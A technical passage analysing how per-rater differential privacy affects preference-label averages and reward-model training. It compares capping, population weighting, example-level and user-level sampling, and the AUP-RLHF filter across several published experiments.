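In the ten-rater example at ε = 1, T is 50, the second-largest contribution. Each of the heavy rater's 550 votes for the long answer becomes 0.545 instead of 1, and the other raters' votes stay at 0. Before noise is added, the average is 30%, compared with 55% without a limit and 10% with a cap of 50. The heavy rater still supplies 55% of the values in the average, but those values are now near neutral, whereas a cap shifts weight to the other raters. Shrinking therefore suits a developer who wants to stay close to the pooled average, as Rameshwar and Tandon do, but not one who wants the average over people.

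In simulations, Rameshwar and Tandon's method was considerably more accurate than the rule of Amin and colleagues. One test resembled the example above, with 100 users who supplied one value each and one user who supplied ten. The older rule did slightly worse there than adding noise without a cap, partly because it used half of its ε to find the cap. Rameshwar and Tandon use no ε to find the cap because they treat the number of values from each user as public. Their guarantee therefore does not protect that number, even if it is sensitive.

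Cummings and colleagues use other users' data to reduce the noise. Their private method limits each user's weight, then clips each user's average to a range around a first private estimate of the population average. A heavy user's average contains little random noise, so if users are similar, it should lie close to everyone else's and the range can be narrow.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 users. The heaviest has 10,000 data points, the next 5,000, the next 3,333 and so on, and users' rates typically differ from the average by only one percentage point. The heaviest user supplies about a tenth of the data, so adding noise to the plain average would cause an error of roughly 0.1/ε. With narrow ranges, the error is about 0.003/ε, ignoring constants. Under these conditions, the noise increases the error by at most a constant factor, however large the dataset.

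The guarantee requires that the heaviest user not have too much more data than the median user. The permitted ratio grows with the number of users, but 900 to 1 is well beyond it for 101 raters. The guarantee also relies on users being similar. If a heavy rater's taste really is far from the average, that rater's own average would be clipped to the edge of the range, however many labels support it.

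### Who loses under a cap

The rater with 900 labels may be the only one from a small group. Suppose this rater is the only one who uses a screen reader, and the only one who judged answers written for screen readers. This rater's share of the labels on those comparisons is 100% with or without a cap, so a cap can't raise the effective number of raters above one and only adds noise. With τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.21, a cap of 10 raises the variance of the estimate from 0.040 to 0.061. Amin and colleagues, in their later paper, likewise warn that strict limits cut off the tail of the data, which may be its most interesting part.

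It is better to decide whom the system is meant to serve and set the weights accordingly than to exempt such raters from the cap. The number of labels a group supplies is a poor measure of how much it should count. The rater might have supplied 900 labels because the group is large, or because that person had a free month. If screen-reader users are 20% of the intended users, their raters should together have 20% of the weight on questions that affect everyone, however many labels they supplied.

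Suppose that screen-reader users pick the long answer 90% of the time and other people pick it 50% of the time. The average for the intended users is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. The pooled labels give 86%, because the heavy rater has 90% of the weight. A cap of 10 gives 54%, and equal weight for each rater gives 50.4%. Only weighting by the target population gives 58%, and it can still use all 900 labels.

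The same reasoning can favour heavy contributors. If the aim is to satisfy people in as many conversations as possible, someone who has ten times as many conversations should count for more, and the participation-based target of Amin and colleagues is appropriate. This applies to ordinary users who label in proportion to their use, but not to paid annotators, whose number of labels reflects a work schedule.

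However, weights cannot make one person representative of a group. The lone screen-reader user's own tastes would decide the group's entire 20%, and the group would not meet Coyne's condition that raters who represent the public be a random or representative sample. Privacy makes the problem worse, because hiding a person with a 20% share at ε = 1 requires noise with a variance of 0.08, or a typical error of 28 percentage points. If ten screen-reader users shared the 20% equally, the noise variance would fall to 0.0008, a typical error of about 3 points, and their individual tastes would partly cancel out.

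## What rater-level bounds cost in training experiments

A developer who trains a reward model with a per-rater guarantee adds noise to every parameter at every step, whereas estimating an average requires adding noise to only one number. The loss of accuracy depends on how many raters there are, how many labels each supplies, and how similar the raters are.

### What more labels per rater can buy

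Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning with User-Level Privacy* that, with n raters who each supply m labels, the extra error from a per-rater guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/(n√m). Doubling the number of raters therefore halves the extra error. Halving it with the same raters would require four times as many labels from each.

The improvement with m, the number of items each person supplies, depends on the method. *Learning discrete distributions* (2020) studied how to estimate the frequencies of a set of symbols. With the standard kinds of noise, the error that privacy adds stays the same as m grows, because the noise must be large enough to hide any possible person's data, however unusual. A better method reduces that error by a factor of about √m in some settings.

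The better methods rely on averages varying less than single labels. If each rater's labels come from the same distribution, the average of 100 labels varies only a tenth as much as a single label, so the noise has to hide only the small differences between raters' averages. *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Asi and Liu, 2024) applied this idea to training. Its method removes raters whose average gradients lie far from the others, then adds noise in proportion to the spread of the rest. In theory, the method's error shrinks as fast as any method's can.

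This assumes that raters are alike. If they differ, the variance of their averages is τ² + σ²/m, in the notation of the previous section, and more labels from each rater shrink only the second term. With τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.21, going from one label to five reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.29, but no number of labels could reduce it below 0.2.

Theoretical work also often leaves out raters who label much more than others. Pla, Vono and Richard note in *Distribution-Aware Mean Estimation under User-level Local Differential Privacy* that earlier work on their problem assumed the same number of samples from every user.

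The theoretical methods are also hard to use. In *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Lowy, Liu and Asi (2024) call existing methods impractical in many large-scale settings, partly because the number of users must grow polynomially with the number of parameters. Charles and colleagues write that one general method must search for a suitable subset of the data, which can take longer than any polynomial in the number of examples. Most training experiments therefore use one of two simpler methods. Example-level sampling caps each person's examples and clips every gradient, while user-level sampling clips each person's average gradient.

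### Comparing the two methods on an equal budget

Charles and colleagues gave both methods the same number of gradient calculations per training step. They fine-tuned a language model with 350 million parameters, which is small by current standards, on two collections of text.

| | Stack Overflow | CC-News |
|---|---|---|
| "Users" | 342,477 people | 7,417 websites |
| Training examples | 135.8 million | 661,600 |
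| Median per user | 183 | 16 |
| Most from one user | 194,200 | 24,400 |
| Cap that worked well | 128 | 16 |

For example-level sampling, a cap near the median worked well at every ε from 1 to 64, even though it discarded most of the data. A cap of 128 keeps at most a third of the Stack Overflow examples, and a cap of 16 keeps at most 18% of CC-News. By contrast, the median was a poor cap for counting totals.

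On Stack Overflow, the loss of data mattered less than its size suggests. Training for 10,000 steps with 1,024 examples per step uses about 10 million examples, and tens of millions could remain after the cap. At this budget, training would not have used most of the discarded examples even without the cap.

With user-level sampling, the developer must divide the budget between including more people and taking more examples from each. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, the best approach was to take one example per person until each step included 512 people, and only then to take more from each. The best combination always had at least ten times as many people as examples per person. Earlier experiments in federated learning had used 1,000 people with 256 examples each, but 4,096 people with 64 examples each gave a better model for about the same amount of computing.

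Training many models to find the best combination would be expensive, so Charles and colleagues developed a rule for choosing it in advance:

1. Start with a small number of people and one example from each.
2. Estimate how much the noise would fall if the number of examples per person doubled. To do this, compute average gradients for a sample of people and see how much shorter they become.
3. Calculate how much the noise would fall if the number of people doubled.
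4. Double whichever reduces the noise more, and repeat until the budget runs out.

On both datasets, this did about as well at most budgets as a procedure that could see the resulting loss before each doubling.

The better sampling method depends on how varied each person's gradients are. User-level sampling includes a person's whole contribution in one step or not at all, while example-level sampling includes a few examples at a time. Large contributions use up disproportionately more privacy, so spreading them out uses less. When all of a person's gradients point in the same direction, example-level sampling needed less noise in nearly all the cases that Charles and colleagues calculated. When the gradients are at right angles, their average is shorter than the individual gradients, and user-level sampling often needed less noise, particularly with a small ε or a large budget.

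A simulation gave similar results. The researchers estimated an average from 256 people with 16 data points each, and varied how much each person's data differed. User-level sampling with one data point per person always did at least about as well as example-level sampling. Using more points per person helped when a person's own data varied a lot, when ε was small or when the budget was large.

One rater's preference labels could produce either varied or similar gradients. Each gradient depends on the text, so the gradients vary when a rater judges many kinds of prompt. But if a rater always prefers the longer response, and the responses differ mainly in length, the gradients mostly point in the same direction. The case for user-level sampling is therefore weaker for raters like this, whose influence a developer may most want to limit.

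In the language-model experiments, user-level sampling did at least as well as example-level sampling on Stack Overflow at every ε and budget. The advantage was largest for small ε and large budgets. Private fine-tuning with either method also improved on the original model.

### A disagreement about CC-News

CC-News has too few websites for the noise to average out well. Charles and colleagues therefore calculated the noise as if there were 74,170 websites, ten times the actual 7,417. This is a reasonable way to study how a larger dataset would behave, but the real websites received weaker protection than the ε values in the main CC-News results indicate.

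Two accounts of the research also differ on which method did better on CC-News. In the 2024 paper, user-level sampling did better in many settings, especially with a large compute budget or a small ε, which means stronger privacy. A Google post from May 2025 presents the work under a later title, *Learning with User-Level Differential Privacy Under Fixed Compute Budgets*. Ganesh and Charles also conclude there that user-level sampling is usually better, but they name CC-News as an exception when they wanted more privacy or used little compute.

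The accounts agree about budgets but contradict each other about strong privacy. The post does not explain the difference, which may come from new experiments for the retitled version. The inflated number of websites is a less likely explanation. In a separate test at ε = 4, Charles and colleagues raised the assumed number of websites from 7,417 to 74,170 and then to 741,700, and each increase helped example-level sampling more than user-level sampling. Going back to the true number should therefore have favoured user-level sampling.

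User-level sampling looks like the safer choice for a developer with hundreds of thousands of contributors. Most preference datasets have at most a few thousand raters, which is closer to the number of users in CC-News. A developer who wants strict privacy with that few raters should try both methods.

### How much of the cost comes from noise

Chua and colleagues compared the same two methods on smaller datasets. The Enron dataset had 240,173 training emails from about 18,000 senders. BookSum, a collection of book summaries, had 9,600 training records from about 180 books, and the researchers treated each book as the unit to protect. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models, mainly the smallest one, which has 125 million parameters.

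They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. The table gives results on Enron for different numbers of emails per sender. For example-level sampling, this number is a permanent cap, and for user-level sampling, it is the number drawn each time a sender is selected.

| Emails per sender | 2 | 5 | 10 |
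|---|---|---|---|
| Example-level, no noise | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 |
| Example-level, ε = 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 |
| Example-level, ε = 1 | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 |
| User-level, no noise | 22.87 | 19.67 | 18.64 |
| User-level, ε = 8 | 30.12 | 30.29 | 29.87 |
| User-level, ε = 1 | 34.37 | 35.02 | 34.01 |

In the rows without noise, tightening the cap from 10 emails to 2 raised perplexity by 3.5, even though a cap of 2 keeps at most 15% of the emails. Adding noise for a privacy guarantee at a cap of 10 raised perplexity by 9.0 for ε = 8 and by 15.7 for ε = 1. A developer who only wants to stop a few people from dominating can use a cap without noise and avoid the larger increase.

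The cap may have reduced performance less than these figures suggest. If the test emails were split among senders as unevenly as the training emails, the senders with the most emails also had the most influence on the score. A test that weighted every sender equally would show a smaller loss from the cap.

Chua and colleagues then chose the best settings for each method:

| | Enron, example-level | Enron, user-level | BookSum, example-level | BookSum, user-level |
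|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| ε = 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| ε = 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| ε = 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

They conclude that user-level sampling consistently does better, but the largest difference is 0.2, and example-level sampling was slightly ahead in one of the eight comparisons. Differences this small could easily be chance. In the earlier table, at ε = 1, user-level sampling did worse with five emails per sender than with two or ten, by 0.65 and 1.01, for no obvious reason.

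The comparison also disadvantaged example-level sampling. When a sender had fewer emails than the cap, the program repeated some to reach it. The median sender had two emails, so with a cap of 10, most senders' emails appeared several times. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hurt the model.

Their results also suggest that the median is a less reliable rule for choosing a cap. On Enron, the best cap was 5 at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 8, both above the median of 2, though the repeated emails make this hard to interpret. On BookSum, the median was 28.5, but at ε = 1 a cap of 2 did as well as any other.

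The choice of emails mattered more than the sampling method. With user-level sampling at ε = 1, perplexity was 35.68 when the program chose each sender's shortest emails and 34.01 when it joined all of a sender's emails and drew a random stretch of text. Preference labels can't be joined like this, but a developer who caps the number of labels per rater still has to decide which ones to keep. Keeping the most informative labels could improve the model, but those labels could be less typical of the rater.

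On BookSum, perplexity hardly changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 8, and stayed well above the 24.1 to 25.6 that the two methods reached without noise at 10 records per book. The dataset had only about 180 books to protect, so the model probably learned little from private training at any of these values of ε. This supports the advice of Ponomareva and colleagues that private fine-tuning needs tens of thousands of protected units.

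Each training step took only 4% to 9% longer than without privacy, whichever method the researchers used. The larger drawback is that each step needs more people to reduce the effect of the noise.

### A method designed for preference labels

Zhang and colleagues applied per-rater privacy to RLHF itself. Their method, AUP-RLHF, builds on the work of Asi and Liu. It trains a reward model on the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but treats each rater's labels as a single contribution. The method depends on a distance that the papers call τ. It is written here as ρ, because τ² already stands for the variance between raters. Each training step goes as follows:

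1. Draw a random batch of raters and average the gradients of each one's labels.
2. For each rater, find what share of the batch has an average gradient within distance ρ of theirs. Take the mean of these shares and add noise. If the result is below about four-fifths, stop training.
3. For each rater, find what share of the batch lies within 2ρ. Keep the rater if the share is at least two-thirds and drop them if it is below half. In between, keep them with a probability that rises from 0 to 1.
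4. Average the remaining raters' gradients, add noise in proportion to ρ, and update the model.

The final reward model is the average of the models from all the steps. In the full version, the developer divides the raters into groups of increasing size and trains on one group after another, but the experiments used a single group.

This procedure removes raters whose gradients are far from the rest, so that no remaining rater can move the average by much. It doesn't shorten any gradients, as clipping does.

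The raters it removes may simply have unusual tastes. Suppose a batch contains 90 raters with one taste and 10 with another, and the two groups' gradients are far apart. The mean share in step 2 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so training continues, and step 3 drops all 10 raters in the minority. With 80 raters and 20, the mean share is 68%, so training stops. Ignoring noise in the test, a distinct minority of up to about 11% has no influence on the model, and a larger one prevents training. Under user-level sampling, the 10 raters would keep 10% of the weight.

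### What the error bounds promise

Zhang and colleagues compare AUP-RLHF with randomized response. For n raters with m labels each and d features, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the error in the reward model's weights is at most of the order of

- d√m / (√n ε) for randomized response, when m is large
- d/√(mn) + d√d / (√m n ε) for AUP-RLHF.

The first part of the second bound is the ordinary error from having a limited number of labels, and the second part is the error added by privacy. More labels per rater increase the error of randomized response but reduce that of AUP-RLHF. For 1,800 raters with 50 labels each, 1,000 features and ε = 3, the bound for randomized response is about 13 times the bound for AUP-RLHF, ignoring constants.

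They also proved that no method with a per-rater guarantee can have an error below the order of d/√(mn) + √d/(√m n ε). The privacy term in their own bound is larger than the one in this limit by a factor of d. They attribute the gap to an assumption about how well the labels cover the features.

At these sizes, the bound does not really describe the experiment. To prove it, Zhang and colleagues set ρ to

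4B log(n d m e^ε T / δ) / √m,

where B is the greatest length of a response's feature list and T, the number of steps, is of the order of (mn)². With the numbers above and δ = 10⁻⁵, the logarithm is about 56 and ρ is about 31B. But a label's gradient is never longer than 2B, so two raters' averages can never be more than 4B apart. The filter would keep everyone, and the noise would be greater than with ordinary clipping. Each rater would need roughly 4,800 labels before ρ fell below 4B. The experiments must have used a much smaller ρ, for which the bound on the error has no proof.

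Randomized response is also a weak baseline in this comparison, because Zhang and colleagues divide ε among all of a rater's labels. With 50 labels and a total ε of 8, the program flips 46% of choices, and all 50 together carry as much information as 0.32 of a true label. If the developer kept only four labels from each rater and gave each an ε of 2, the four would carry as much as 2.3 true labels. Capping the number of labels per rater would therefore have made the older method much stronger. At a total ε of 3, as calculated earlier, even a single label given the whole ε carries more information than 50 labels that share it.

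The error grows with m because the developer divides ε among the labels, which is avoidable. Theory on local privacy, where people randomise their own data before the developer sees it (as in randomised response), also supports this. *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (2024) found that, for data within fixed limits, the error in this setting shrinks at the same rate whether the guarantee covers one item or everything a person holds.

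Under local privacy, extra labels from each rater can't replace extra raters. Berrett (2025), in *Rate optimality and phase transition for user-level local differential privacy*, proved that, in general, the error can't fall to zero with a fixed number of users, however much data each user holds.

### Results on film reviews and summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on two tasks. In one, a chatbot learned to write positive film reviews, using 10 labels from each of 2,500 raters. In the other, it learned to summarise Reddit posts, using 50 labels from each of 1,800 raters. The chatbots had 2 and 7 billion parameters, and training changed only the last layer of each reward model. The researchers compared AUP-RLHF with randomized response, example-level sampling and user-level sampling.

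AUP-RLHF did better than the other private methods on both tasks. On the summarization task, GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the same model before preference training. For the 2-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the AUP-RLHF summaries in 39% of comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8.

A score below 50% means that training on the preference labels made the summaries worse. This happened with every private method at ε = 3, a moderate formal guarantee, though the result might have been different with many more raters. At ε = 8, the labels improved the summaries, but the guarantee was weak, because an attacker's odds about a rater could change by a factor of nearly 3,000.

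The settings may also have made user-level sampling perform worse than it could have. Each step used 50 raters with 10 labels each. On Stack Overflow data, Charles and colleagues found it best to include about 500 people before taking a second example from anyone. Preference labels may behave differently, but 500 raters with one label each would have been a natural alternative that took the same amount of computing.

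Zhang and colleagues also report how much noise their method and user-level sampling added in the summary task:

| Labels per rater | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP-RLHF, ε = 1 | 0.366 | 0.586 | 1.051 | 2.429 |
| User-level sampling, ε = 1 | 1.101 | 1.284 | 1.631 | 2.402 |
| AUP-RLHF, ε = 3 | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.246 | 0.461 |
| User-level sampling, ε = 3 | 0.726 | 0.809 | 0.928 | 1.182 |
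| AUP-RLHF, ε = 8 | 0.086 | 0.102 | 0.128 | 0.189 |
| User-level sampling, ε = 8 | 0.531 | 0.578 | 0.639 | 0.750 |

AUP-RLHF added less noise in 11 of the 12 cases and slightly more in the other, which was ε = 1 with 50 labels per rater. Noise rose with the number of labels per rater because the researchers kept the total number of labels fixed, so more labels per rater meant fewer raters in each step.

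In the table, AUP-RLHF's advantage over user-level sampling shrinks as the number of labels per rater grows. At ε = 1, AUP-RLHF added a third as much noise as user-level sampling when each rater gave 5 labels, and about the same amount when each gave 50. The advantage should have grown, because AUP-RLHF benefits when raters' averages are close together, and more labels per rater should bring them closer. A change in the clipping limit C between the columns might explain the discrepancy, but the published lists of training settings give neither C nor ρ.

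### Whether real raters are similar enough

Chua and colleagues had already examined Asi and Liu's method and decided that it would not help on their data. The method adds less noise than ordinary user-level sampling only if ρ is less than about a tenth of C. In both of their datasets, ρ would have had to be about as large as C, so the average gradients were roughly ten times too spread out.

The reason for the strict requirement lies in the formula for the noise. User-level sampling adds noise in proportion to C. The filtered method adds it in proportion to

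ρ √(8 log(e^ε T / δ)).

At ε = 3, with 1,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the square root is about 13. The filtered method also uses half of its ε to check whether the raters' averages are close together, which leaves less for the gradients. It therefore has an advantage only when those averages are very similar.

A ratio of about 1 suggests that the gradients had little in common, since two gradients of length C at right angles to each other are 1.4C apart. The lower noise in Zhang and colleagues' table would have required their reward models' averages to be more than ten times closer than that, relative to C.

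Both results could be correct. Chua and colleagues trained language models, whose gradients can differ in a great many dimensions, on emails by people who write about different things. Training only the last layer of a reward model leaves far fewer dimensions. Raters in the film task also had little to disagree about, since the aim was just to sound positive.

How the labels were divided among the "raters" may matter even more. Zhang and colleagues give the number of labels per rater but do not explain how they assigned labels to raters. Real annotators seldom supply exactly 50 labels each, so the raters may well be artificial groups. If they formed these groups at random, each would mix many people's judgements, and all the groups would look alike.

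The size of this effect can be calculated for an average. With 50 labels per rater, real raters' averages vary with variance τ² + σ²/50. If the labels are shuffled among artificial raters, the variance falls to (τ² + σ²)/50. With τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.21, the standard deviation is 0.21 for real raters and 0.07 for artificial ones. Shuffling therefore makes raters look three times as similar as they are, and AUP-RLHF exploits this similarity. Shuffling would also remove the consistent minorities that the filter might otherwise drop.

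An experiment with real rater identities could settle the question. Community Alignment would suit it, because it has 3,603 raters with a median of 67 labels each. It could go as follows:

1. Train a reward model without privacy and save it at several points in training.
2. At each point, compute every rater's average gradient over the same number of labels, and measure how far apart the averages are relative to the best value of C for user-level sampling.
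3. Shuffle the labels among the raters and measure again.
4. Train reward models privately by AUP-RLHF, user-level sampling, example-level sampling and randomized response with a tight cap, all with the same ε. Do this with both the real and the shuffled identities.
5. Test how well each model predicts the choices of raters whose labels it never saw.

If the real averages are less than about a tenth of C apart and AUP-RLHF predicts new raters' choices best, the filter is worth using. If the averages are that close only after shuffling, the filter's advantage comes from artificial raters. If they are too far apart both before and after shuffling, Chua and colleagues' result extends to preference labels, and ordinary clipping is the better choice.

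The test should also report accuracy separately for people with minority tastes. A model could predict the average rater's choices better because the filter had removed everyone who disagreed.
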